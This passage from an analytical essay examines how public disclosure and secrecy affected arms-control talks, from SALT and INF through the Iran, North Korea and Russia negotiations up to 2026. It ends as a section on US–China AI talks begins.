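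In the weeks before Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Moscow in March, Carter told the United Nations and American reporters that he wanted deep cuts, but he did not give the full figures. In Moscow, Vance proposed a ceiling of 1,800 to 2,000 instead of 2,400. The Soviets would also have to cut their largest modern missiles from about 300 to 150, although the United States had no comparable missiles. As an alternative, Vance offered to sign an agreement based on Vladivostok and leave cruise missiles and Backfire for later.

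Brezhnev rejected both proposals. Vance told reporters in Moscow about the rejection, and Carter said that he would consider building more weapons if the Soviets were not negotiating in good faith. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, then gave a rare press conference, where he denounced the American proposals as one-sided and revealed much of their content. The White House responded with its own briefing.

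Brezhnev would probably have rejected the same terms in private. He had invested much of his authority in Vladivostok, the proposed cuts fell mostly on weapons the Soviets valued highly, and he resented Carter's criticism of Soviet human rights abuses. But the publicity turned his refusal into a public quarrel, in which each government defended its position in detail.

The quarrel didn't last, and in May Vance and Gromyko agreed on a framework that combined limits close to Vladivostok with temporary restrictions on some newer weapons. Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, with a ceiling that would fall from 2,400 to 2,250. Carter's earlier publicity probably hurt him more at this stage, because senators who disliked the treaty could compare it with the deeper cuts he had asked for in 1977.

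### A walk in the woods

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles there from late 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. The plan called for 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which the Soviets feared more because they would arrive much faster.

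In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan publicly proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Arguing for it a month earlier, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had predicted that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it, but thought that the United States would look good whether they did or not, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The offer was at least partly designed to fail, like those Groseclose and McCarty described. The Soviets rejected it and proposed a limit of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, counting British and French weapons as American.

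Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, looked for a compromise without asking permission. In July 1982 he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods above Geneva. They sat on a pile of logs and went through papers that Nitze had prepared.

Under their formula, each side could have 75 launchers for intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Americans would use theirs for cruise missiles and would not deploy the Pershing II. Each cruise missile launcher carried four single-warhead missiles, so the Americans would have 300 warheads. The Soviets would have 75 SS-20s with 225 warheads, and could keep 90 more in Asia. Each side could also have 150 intermediate-range aircraft. British and French weapons would not count toward these limits.

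ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of oral history from American diplomats, includes two officials' accounts of what happened in Washington. Thomas Graham, who served on Nitze's delegation, recalled that the military chiefs initially favoured the formula and that Reagan was inclined to accept it. But when Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official who had been away, heard about it, he had Weinberger ask for another meeting, and Reagan turned the formula down.

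Peter Swiers, a State Department official, thought the formula was flawed for two other reasons. The first was that it would be harder to verify. Under a total ban, a single SS-20 would prove a violation, but if the Soviets could keep 75, inspectors would have to count mobile missiles that were easy to hide. The second was that West European leaders had publicly committed themselves to the zero option because the Americans had insisted on it. Carter had recently embarrassed the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, by cancelling a nuclear weapon that Schmidt had reluctantly defended, and Swiers did not want to embarrass the allies again. The public offer had therefore become hard to abandon, even though one of its main advocates had expected the Soviets to refuse it.

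Moscow also rejected the formula, probably because it thought it could hold out for no American missiles at all, as Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* suggested. Edward Rowny, who led the American delegation in the parallel talks on long-range weapons, recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets had rejected it before Washington did. If so, the argument between Nitze and Perle did not affect the outcome.

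The public learned of the walk in January 1983, when Reagan dismissed Eugene Rostow, the arms-control director who had supported Nitze. The *New York Times* reported the details and cited the episode as one reason for the dismissal. Two days later a *Washington Post* article, which appears in the CIA's *Gromyko Warns Against Deploying NATO Missiles; Proposes New Offer* (1983), traced a recent Soviet offer to the same conversations.

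Both governments had rejected the formula months before the leak, so the leak could not have caused its failure. The leak might have made Reagan more flexible, since afterward, in March, he offered an interim agreement under which each side would keep an equal number of warheads. But a senior State Department official had argued in September 1982 that the American position had to change, and the director of central intelligence had given a similar warning in November, so Reagan might well have made the offer without the leak.

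### A walk in the park

By autumn the deadlock was worse. The Soviets rejected any new American missiles, while the Americans would not accept a deal that left them with none and let the Soviets keep SS-20s. The Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), an American planning paper, had predicted that the Soviets would use publicity to try to stop the deployment altogether rather than reduce or delay it.

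Kvitsinsky suggested to Nitze at a dinner on 26 October that the Americans propose equal reductions, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. The United States would give up all 572 missiles, and the Soviets would remove 572 warheads from Europe. Kvitsinsky said this would leave the Soviets about 120 SS-20s, down from 243. To reach 572 warheads, they would also have had to scrap about 200 older single-warhead missiles. Nitze asked whether each side might cut 472 instead, which would leave the United States with 100 missiles. Kvitsinsky replied that it was "572 or nothing".

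On 13 November, Nitze and Kvitsinsky met in Geneva's botanic garden. Kvitsinsky said he had been instructed to tell Nitze that if the Americans proposed equal reductions of 572, Moscow would accept and would set aside the question of British and French weapons for the time being. Nitze agreed to pass this on but warned that Washington would not present a Soviet proposal as its own.

Nitze worried that the Soviets would present the proposal as his, and that West Europeans would then think Washington had disowned its own negotiator again, just as the West German parliament was about to vote on the missiles. At his suggestion, American officials told allied governments on 15 November that the proposal was Soviet. Two days later, Soviet ambassadors delivered letters in five West European capitals saying that it was Nitze's.

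The Wilson Center's *Information for Soviet Embassies on the Strategic Arms Reduction Negotiations* (1983) contains the text of a Soviet message of this kind. The message matches Nitze's account on most points. In both, the United States would deploy none of its 572 missiles, the Soviet Union would keep 122 to 127 SS-20s, and Moscow would consider the plan if Washington officially proposed it. But the Soviet message attributes the whole idea, including postponing the British and French question, to Nitze.

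In a quarrel on 19 November, Nitze accused the Soviets of misrepresenting their own suggestion, and Kvitsinsky insisted that the proposal was American. Time concluded that people might never know whether Kvitsinsky had sincerely tried for a last-minute deal and then lost Moscow's support, or had set a trap.

The quarrel embittered the negotiators but doesn't seem to have changed the outcome. Helmut Kohl, who had replaced Schmidt as chancellor, had a majority of 58 seats, and the West German parliament approved the missiles on 22 November. The next day the Soviets walked out of the talks because of the deployment. If the Soviet letters were meant to divide the allies, the American warning two days earlier probably reduced their effect. The quarrel also shows that an unwritten offer gives little protection to the person who hears it, since without a joint record of the conversation in the garden,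 each government could say that the other had made the first concession.

### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

The superpowers resumed talks in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In October 1986, he and Reagan met at Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Each side would have kept only 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. But Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defence against missiles, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without signing an agreement.

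Both sides began describing the offers to reporters that evening, and both leaders soon gave televised speeches. Each blamed the other for the failure. They disagreed about what Reagan had offered for the second five years. American officials said he had proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles. The Soviets said he had agreed to eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers, and quoted from their own notes. The American record, which the government released much later, shows why the accounts differed. The written proposal covered ballistic missiles, but Reagan had also said in conversation that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him.

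The two accounts agreed much more closely on intermediate-range missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that an agreement on these missiles wait for one on missile defence, and in July he also gave up the 100 warheads in Asia. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It eliminated 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones.

Publicity may have helped in one respect. Some West European leaders and NATO commanders were uneasy about losing all the new American missiles, but their governments had publicly called for the zero option since 1981, so they could hardly reject it once the Soviets agreed. Graham thought the zero option had looked like an attempt to sabotage the talks, but noted that the two sides eventually signed it.

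The publicity after Reykjavik probably mattered less. Both delegations already had the figures in their notes, and the treaty went further by eliminating all of these missiles on both sides. ADST attributes the treaty largely to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise to power, and Moscow's realisation that it was better off without this class of missile than facing the Pershing II. The public argument over missile defence seems, if anything, to have hardened positions. Reagan campaigned in the November congressional elections on his refusal to give up the programme, and the two countries did not sign a treaty reducing long-range weapons until 1991.

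### The cases compared

| What became public | Who disclosed it | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed principle for SALT, May 1971 | Both governments, jointly | After a private compromise | Agreements in May 1972 |
| American SALT position, July 1971 | Leaker to a newspaper | During live talks | Talks continued |
| Kissinger's Vietnam talks and the American plan, January 1972 | United States, openly | At deadlock | No private meeting until May |
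| Draft Vietnam agreement, October 1972 | North Vietnam, openly | After the United States delayed signing | More bargaining and bombing, then an agreement in January 1973 |
| Carter's aim of deep cuts, then the proposals, March 1977 | United States, then both governments separately | Before and just after the Moscow talks | Rejection, a new framework in May, and a treaty in 1979 |
| "Walk in the woods" formula, January 1983 | Leaker to a newspaper | Months after both capitals rejected it | Talks continued without a deal |
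| "Walk in the park" proposal, November 1983 | Each government, blaming the other | Days before the West German vote | Soviet walkout over the deployment |
| Offers at Reykjavik, October 1986 | Both governments, separately | After the summit failed | INF Treaty in December 1987 |

None of the one-sided disclosures quickly produced the concession the disclosing government wanted, but none clearly ended a negotiation either. This suggests that governments with strong reasons to talk will tolerate a good deal of bad faith. North Vietnam, for example, complained about Nixon's speech and then negotiated with Kissinger for the rest of the year.

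These cases are few and famous, and governments tend to go public when talks are already in trouble, so the cases can't show how often disclosure works. The joint announcement of 1971 looks best in the table partly because Kissinger and Dobrynin had settled the difficult question beforehand. The cases are better evidence about motives. In most of them, the government that went public was addressing its own voters or either side's allies at least as much as the other government.

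### Did secrecy weaken support for arms control?

Critics of SALT argued that the American government kept too much secret. From 1969 to 1976, a small group within the executive branch conducted most of the debate over what to propose. Both supporters and sceptics of arms control came to treat this secrecy as a sign that the talks were serious. But the critics said the secrecy kept outside specialists, journalists and much of Congress from discussing specific limits, so few people outside the government were prepared to improve or defend an agreement.

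The secrecy was also one-sided, because the Soviets heard each American proposal at the negotiating table and American voters did not. *International Security Negotiations* (Wheeler, 2006) gives an earlier and more extreme example: at the 1945 Yalta conference, Stalin had confidential information from at least one senior member of the American delegation about how the Americans planned to negotiate. Secrecy could also extend to a government's own officials. The Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly asked an American delegate at SALT not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians.

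Kissinger made the usual case for secrecy after the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, leaked in June 1971. Delzer, writing for the Nixon Foundation, quotes his warning to Nixon that if other powers thought Washington could not control leaks, "they will not agree to secret negotiations". Kissinger was especially worried about his secret talks with China, then at a delicate stage. But those talks went ahead, and SALT continued after Beecher's article. Kissinger was also arguing against leaks, and a government could brief senators in confidence without giving anything to a newspaper.

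Congress's response to the 1972 arms agreements is mixed evidence on whether secret negotiation weakened support for them. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2, so secrecy did not prevent ratification. But many members of Congress disliked the interim agreement, which let the Soviets have more missiles than the United States, and Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand equal numbers in any future treaty. In 1974 Jackson also accused Kissinger of making an undisclosed side deal about Soviet submarine missiles. Kissinger denied it, but his habit of negotiating in private made the accusation easier to believe.

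The Carter administration was more open with Congress and let members attend the SALT II talks as advisers, but the treaty faced much stronger opposition than the agreements of 1972. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one. Many of the treaty's opponents objected to its terms, not to how Carter had negotiated them. *The Nitze Scenario*, another chapter of the Nitze biography, describes how Nitze argued that SALT had failed to stop the Soviet build-up, using charts that compared the weight Soviet and American missiles could carry. Nitze would still have opposed the treaty if the talks had been more open, though he would have had better figures for his charts.

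Secrecy probably did more harm inside the government. Wheeler says the hardest negotiations are sometimes those with other agencies and with Congress, and Kissinger and Nitze both tried to postpone them. Kissinger left Smith's experts out and came back with terms that were ambiguous about submarines. Nitze told almost nobody about his formula until he had shown it to Kvitsinsky, so its opponents in Washington first heard of it as something a subordinate had done without permission. Perle would probably have opposed it anyway, but if Nitze had first sounded out the military chiefs and a few allies, he would have had supporters ready when Perle returned to Washington.

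## Disclosure in nuclear talks with Iran, North Korea and Russia

Most of the Cold War talks involved two governments, and each could usually keep a secret if its own officials did. Later nuclear talks have often included mediators, allies and rival great powers, so more people can disclose what happens or resent being left out.

### Brazil publishes a letter from Obama

In June 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, that a research reactor in Tehran was running out of fuel. Iran had a stock of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power stations or be enriched further for a bomb. The United States and Russia proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of it abroad, and that Russia and France turn it into fuel for the reactor. Iran accepted this in principle on 1 October, then asked for changes that the others refused,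 and the talks deadlocked.

Brazil and Turkey tried to revive the idea. On 20 April 2010 President Barack Obama wrote to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, that exporting the uranium "would build confidence and reduce regional tensions". He urged Brazil to press Iran to let Turkey hold it until the fuel was ready. On 17 May Lula and the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, persuaded Iran to agree. As Crail recounts in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*, the United States responded coolly, and the next day the permanent members of the UN Security Council sent the other members a draft resolution imposing new sanctions on Iran.

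By 28 May the full text of Obama's letter was on a Brazilian website. Prospect's *Are Obama's hands tied on Iran?* (2010) attributes the letter's release to Lula. At a State Department briefing that day, Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post pointed out that the letter omitted two of Washington's objections to the deal: Iran had started enriching uranium to 20 per cent, much closer to weapons grade, and its stockpile had grown.

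A senior official replied that the letter "wasn't intended as negotiating instructions", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on Nuclear Nonproliferation Efforts with Regard to Iran* (2010). Other officials said they had raised the 20 per cent enrichment in conversation, and that Brazil's UN ambassador had asked Iran about it on 7 May. Celso Amorim, Brazil's foreign minister, had already told reporters that nobody had made it a condition. Both accounts could be true, since a government can mention a concern without saying that the deal depends on it.

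The objection about the stockpile was substantial. By French estimates, 1,200 kilograms was three-quarters of Iran's stock in October 2009 but only 50 to 60 per cent by May 2010. The swap would have left Iran with up to 1,200 kilograms, about enough for one weapon after further enrichment. It was therefore worth less to Washington than in the autumn, although this was already largely true when Obama wrote the letter.

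Publishing the letter embarrassed the Americans without giving them a reason to accept the deal. *Clinton Blasts Brazil-Turkey Approach To Iran* (2010) reports that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had just said Brazil's approach made the world "more dangerous, not less". The letter also partly supported her side, because Obama had written that he would keep pursuing sanctions, as Diehl notes in an article for NTI. The Security Council imposed them on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. The same day, the United States, Russia and France sent the IAEA a letter listing their concerns about the swap, according to BASIC (2010), a British-American security think tank. Ten days later Amorim said that Brazil would give up its active role, the campaigning newspaper Peace News reported.

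### The Oman channel

In early 2013 Iran's talks with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China were making little progress. The Iranians didn't want to meet the Americans separately at the same venue because they feared the meeting would become public, according to AP (2013). Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, helped arrange a more private meeting. In March William Burns, the deputy US secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, an adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, flew to Oman on a military plane.

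In *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (2015), an interview given after the final deal, Burns said it would have been very difficult to get any traction "in the glare of publicity". Hassan Rouhani, who campaigned for Iran's presidency in spring 2013 on better relations with the West, apparently did not know about the channel. Al-Monitor (2015) reported that Iran's foreign minister at the time told him only after he had won.

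Burns and Sullivan met the Iranians at least four more times after Rouhani took office in August. Those meetings produced much of the interim agreement that Iran and the six powers reached in Geneva on 24 November. Under the agreement, Iran limited its enrichment in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. When Burns and Sullivan joined the Geneva talks, they stayed at a separate hotel and used service lifts to avoid photographers.

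The secret almost came out soon after the March meeting, when AP heard about it, but the White House and the State Department disputed parts of the story and AP could not confirm it. Officials confirmed the details only as the Geneva talks were ending. Al-Monitor's *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013) appeared the same weekend, also with official confirmation. By then publicity could no longer scare the Iranians away from the first meeting, and the administration had an achievement to explain.

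The formal talks had meanwhile continued despite a public quarrel. After a round in Geneva ended without a deal on 10 November, Secretary of State John Kerry said that the six powers had agreed on a text and "Iran couldn't take it". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, blamed disagreements among the six and hinted that France was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran, U.S. argue over who spoiled nuclear talks* (2013). Iran and the six powers reached agreement two weeks later. Negotiators in the back channel had already settled much of the substance, so neither side needed to win the public argument.

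America's allies were angrier. Washington began telling them about the channel only in late September. On 30 September, Obama told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about that summer's meetings but not the one in March. According to Brookings, France was concerned that the increasingly bilateral talks would exclude its views. It objected to a draft in early November.

After the disclosure, a lawmaker from Netanyahu's party said Israel's leaders felt "stabbed in the back", according to BuzzFeed News' *Israeli Officials Knew White House Was Holding Secret Talks With Iran*. But an Israeli cabinet minister indicated that Israel had found out about the talks on its own. The Saudi adviser Nawaf Obaid said Washington had lied to the kingdom (Business Standard, 2013). Israel National News quotes the complaint that the problem was "how it was done" and reports that the Saudis had also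 known about the channel. Obama telephoned King Abdullah that week. The White House's *Readout of the President's Call with King Abdullah* (2013) describes the call as part of regular consultations and does not mention a quarrel.

If both governments already knew, Washington gained little by hiding the talks from them and lost some trust. But briefing them earlier might not have won them over. Netanyahu opposed the deal itself, and he could have used the extra months to mobilise Congress against it.

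### Two summaries of one framework

On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, Switzerland, the negotiators announced the outline of a final agreement. Zarif and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, read out a short joint statement that contained few figures. The US government published a much longer summary the same day, which specified, for example, that Iran would enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. Iran's foreign ministry issued its own summary.

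The summaries differed most on sanctions. In the American version, the United States and the EU would suspend their sanctions after inspectors verified that Iran had taken its main nuclear steps. In the Iranian version, all economic sanctions would end as soon as the agreement took effect. Zarif complained on Twitter that there was no need to "spin" with fact sheets so early. A week later Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that most of the American summary was wrong and that all sanctions must end on the day of the deal.

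Each government was writing for the people at home who had to approve a deal. In March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved. The Obama administration needed to show Congress that the nuclear limits were strict, while Zarif needed to show Khamenei that sanctions relief would come quickly.

The two sides could still settle the difference in private because it was largely about the order of events. Under the final agreement of July 2015, the main nuclear sanctions would end on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done its part. This let the Americans say that Iran had to act first and the Iranians say that sanctions ended as soon as implementation began. The final text also kept the figure of 5,060 centrifuges. Publishing that figure may have made it harder for Iran to reopen, although the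 negotiators had already agreed on it.

### What North Korea admitted and what it offered

North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement, in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. In October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the US knew North Korea was also secretly trying to enrich uranium. The Americans took the reply of Kang Sok-ju, a senior North Korean diplomat, as an admission. They kept it secret for 12 days, then announced it on 16 October, after reporters had begun to hear about it.

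North Korea replied on 25 October that it had told Kelly it was entitled to have nuclear weapons, which is different from saying it had a programme. It proposed a non-aggression treaty with the United States, and later denied that it was enriching uranium. The two sides had no agreed record of the meeting that could settle what North Korea had said.

In November the United States and its partners decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American announcement was only one cause of these events. Many in the Bush administration already disliked the 1994 agreement, and the intelligence gave them a strong argument against it. But once Americans had heard that North Korea admitted cheating, the president could hardly keep sending it oil while diplomats looked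 for a solution. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant, which supports the American suspicion but doesn't show which account of Kang's words was correct.

President Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, left their Hanoi summit in February 2019 without an agreement, and Trump told reporters that the North Koreans "wanted the sanctions lifted in their entirety". North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, called a press conference around midnight to contradict him. Ri said that North Korea had asked for relief from only five of 11 UN sanctions resolutions, and had offered to dismantle all its facilities for producing nuclear material at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

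American officials then said that those five resolutions, all from 2016 and 2017, contained nearly all the economic pressure. Both sides therefore seem to have been describing the same request, with North Korea counting the resolutions and the Americans estimating their economic effect. This was useful to people outside the talks, but the negotiators already knew it. Ri also said that North Korea's position would not change if the Americans asked for more talks, so the press conference gave Trump no new offer to accept. The leaders met again briefly that June, and talks between their officials in Sweden broke down in October.

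### Russia's draft treaties

On 15 December 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Russia gave the United States two draft treaties, one for Washington and one for NATO. It published both two days later. The drafts would have required NATO to promise never to admit Ukraine or any other new member, and its older members to withdraw the forces they had stationed in Eastern Europe since 1997.

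Governments seldom publish an opening proposal before the other side has answered it. By publishing its drafts, Russia made it harder for President Vladimir Putin to settle quietly for less. NATO had refused for years to rule out admitting new members, and Russia may have meant the drafts to be rejected, like the offers Groseclose and McCarty modelled, although its private expectations are unknown.

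On 26 January 2022 the United States and NATO replied in writing to Russia's demands. The United States asked Russia to keep the American reply confidential, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken argued that diplomacy had a better chance that way. On 2 February the Spanish newspaper *El País* published both replies. They rejected Russia's main demands but included some offers that could have led to a narrower deal. Under one, Russia could have checked that American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland held no cruise missiles, if it let the Americans inspect two Russian missile bases.

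Russia learned nothing from the leak because it already had the documents. The Pentagon's spokesman confirmed that the American reply was authentic and said it proved that Washington took the same position in private as in public. On 17 February Russia published its own answer, complaining that the Americans had ignored its central demands. It invaded Ukraine a week later. European readers could now see that the West had made some reasonable offers, but these readers had no influence over Putin, the only person in Moscow whose approval of a deal mattered.

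Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios exclusive, that the United States asked Russia in November 2026 to propose a new security agreement with Europe. European governments doubted that Russia would honour any deal. Because they would bear the consequences of such an agreement, they have a stronger claim than the Saudis had in 2013 to hear about it from Washington before they read about it in the news.

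### The last day of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, after the two countries had used the one extension it allowed. Russia had publicly proposed that both sides keep observing the limits after the treaty expired.

On the day New START expired, Axios reported that the United States and Russia were close to a deal to keep observing its limits for at least six months while they negotiated a replacement. According to Reuters' *US, Russia close in on deal to continue New START*, negotiators had discussed the deal in Abu Dhabi over the previous 24 hours. The Slovak newspaper Pravda, in a fuller summary of the Axios story, adds that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner took part on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. Both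 presidents still had to approve the plan, and one source confirmed only the discussions, not a deal.

Neither government confirmed the story. The White House declined to comment, and the Kremlin said it was ready to talk if Washington replied constructively to its public proposal. The United States and Russia did not extend the New START treaty. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington. He told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that the Americans wanted to be free to use their "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning their ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026).

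The leak might have hurt the plan by alerting its opponents before Trump had decided. It might also have come from someone who hoped to make it harder for Trump to refuse. The result can be explained without either possibility, because the White House already disliked New START for leaving out China's growing arsenal.

### The American–Iranian memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire in April, and by June Washington and Tehran had negotiated a memorandum to end the war. They would then have 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, including on Iran's nuclear programme. Trump said he would release the text only after a signing ceremony planned for 19 June. Israel asked to see the text and the Americans refused, according to Ynet's *'Secret' US-Iran memo leaked?*.

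The terms still reached the press. On 12 June, Iran's Mehr News Agency published details of a 14-point draft from a source close to the Iranian negotiators (Sputnik, *Iranian Media Publishes 14-Point Iran-US Deal Draft*, 2026). Four days later, the Saudi broadcaster Al Arabiya published what it said was the text, which was already circulating among Iranian exiles. Bloomberg released a draft on 17 June, and CNN obtained one that a diplomat at the G7 summit in France confirmed.

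Xinhua's *Key takeaways from 14-point draft U.S.-Iran memorandum seen by media* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's version of the draft. The United States would lift its naval blockade and immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil. It and its regional partners would ensure at least $300 billion in financing for Iran's reconstruction. Iran would restore shipping through the Gulf and repeat its promise never to make nuclear weapons. The draft left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to the final agreement.

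This was awkward for the administration because one senior official had said that the deal would dismantle Iran's enrichment infrastructure (Raufoglu, *US Official Says 'High-Stakes' Iran Deal Nearly Finalized*). The official replies to the leaks also contradicted each other. According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that summarised CNN's story, a White House spokesperson said that the text did not reflect the real memorandum, while another American official said that it matched what the two sides had signed electronically on 14 June. Iran's semi-official Tasnim agency called the leaks inaccurate.

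American officials also played down the memorandum as a "political document" and said that Iran had made its crucial nuclear commitments separately, through back channels. On 17 June, officials read the draft language aloud to journalists. In their version, Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Both governments signed that day, two days before the planned ceremony.

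The leaks did not stop the signing, and probably forced the administration to explain the terms sooner than it intended. Technical talks followed on 21 and 28 June, but fighting resumed on 8 July. Nothing suggests that the leaks caused the renewed fighting. The memorandum had postponed the hardest questions, much as the Oslo accord did.

Leaving the commitments unwritten looks like the bigger mistake. If Iran did make them, nobody outside the talks could hold Iran to them, and it could later deny them with little consequence. By November the United States was insisting on written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, refused to send the uranium abroad and asked what use an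 agreement would be if war resumed two months later.

The United States and Iran were by then exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described Trump as giving the clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another war. In early December, however, an American official told Axios that no serious talks were under way, according to Lebanon24.

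### Agreement, blame and ratifiers

Motives are easier to guess for governments that disclosed openly than for anonymous leakers.

| Disclosure | Probable main aim | Effect on ratifiers and allies |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's alleged admission, 2002 | Blame, once the story was about to come out | Helped American opponents of the 1994 agreement |
| Obama's letter to Lula, 2010 | Blame | Did not stop the Security Council from approving sanctions |
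| Oman channel, 2013 | Credit for a deal already reached | Angered Israel and Saudi Arabia |
| Rival summaries of the framework, 2015 | Approval at home | Khamenei publicly demanded faster sanctions relief |
| Offers at Hanoi, 2019 | Blame | Little visible effect |
| Russia's draft treaties, 2021 | Blame, or public commitment to its demands | NATO governments jointly refused the main demands |
| American and NATO replies, 2022 | Unknown | Little visible effect |
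| New START plan, 2026 | Unknown | Neither president announced approval |
| Drafts of the Iran memorandum, 2026 | Mixed: Iranian negotiators and critics of the deal both had reasons | Did not prevent signature |

The disclosures of 2013 and 2015 came closest to helping the parties agree, but each followed an agreement. In 2015 each side was promoting terms it had mostly accepted, and the two sides had a few months left to reconcile their versions. No disclosure made during a deadlock produced a concession. Arguing in public after a failed summit probably does not determine whether the sides later reach a deal. The superpowers argued just as openly after Reykjavik, yet they signed a treaty the following year, after Gorbachev dropped a condition. Neither Trump nor Kim dropped one after their failed summit.

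Brazil's release of Obama's letter failed even though it gave Lula good evidence that Iran had accepted terms Obama had encouraged in writing. The Americans objected to Iran's growing stockpile and continued enrichment, and proof that they had changed their demands reduced neither.

### Quiet conversations and legislative consent

In October 2023 a retired State Department adviser predicted that future arms-control agreements would not be treaties and would begin with "stealthy" conversations between diplomats willing to challenge the status quo (Leone, 2023, *No more bilateral treaties; stealth negotiation will key future arms control*). The Oman channel supports the prediction about stealth, because the Iranians might never have come to a meeting they expected to become public. The New START talks in Abu Dhabi also fit the prediction, because with hours left the two presidents had time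 to make only an informal promise.

An agreement that isn't a treaty also doesn't need the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present. New START passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, only four votes more than the 67 it would have needed with every senator present. After the elections of November 2026 the Democrats held a majority, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026), so Trump would need many Democratic votes to ratify a treaty.

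But if a president makes an agreement without Congress's approval, the next president can end it the same way. The 2015 Iran deal was not a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018, as the 47 senators had warned might happen. A government deciding whether to give up something hard to rebuild, such as a stock of enriched uranium, has good reason to ask how long the other side's promise will last. Araghchi asked a version of this question in November.

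Legislative consent does not always prevent withdrawal either. The US Senate approved the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty by large majorities, and later presidents withdrew from both. Consent probably makes withdrawal less likely, since more politicians have voted for the agreement and would have to explain changing their minds, but there is little evidence for this.

A law Congress passed in May 2015 also limits what a president can keep from it. The president must send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it, along with any side agreements, even if the agreement is only a political commitment. That wording seems broad enough to cover the June memorandum, whatever officials called it. But if a promise is made through a back channel and never written down, Congress has no text to review.

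A government can begin talks in secret and still win legislators' consent to a deal if it tells them about the talks along the way. One possible rule for when to do so comes from 2013, when the Obama administration's practice was to tell allies about its talks with Iran once they became substantive. A president could brief a few committee leaders at the same point. They might leak, but they would also have time to say which terms their colleagues would reject. The rule's weakness is that the government holding the talks decides what counts as substantive. Obama left the March meeting out of his briefing to Netanyahu, and in November Netanyahu's colleagues were still angry about the concealment.

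## US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI with each other only since late 2023, and they have published little about these talks except readouts. Most other public information comes from participants who spoke to reporters, and most of the named ones are American. The evidence is therefore thinner than for the nuclear talks, where each side's claims can often be checked against declassified records or leaked texts.

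### Unofficial talks before the official ones

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the North American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The *Financial Times* (2024) revealed the meetings the following January and called them "secret diplomacy". They were closer to unofficial, or Track II, talks, although one participant said that White House, British and Chinese officials had known about them.

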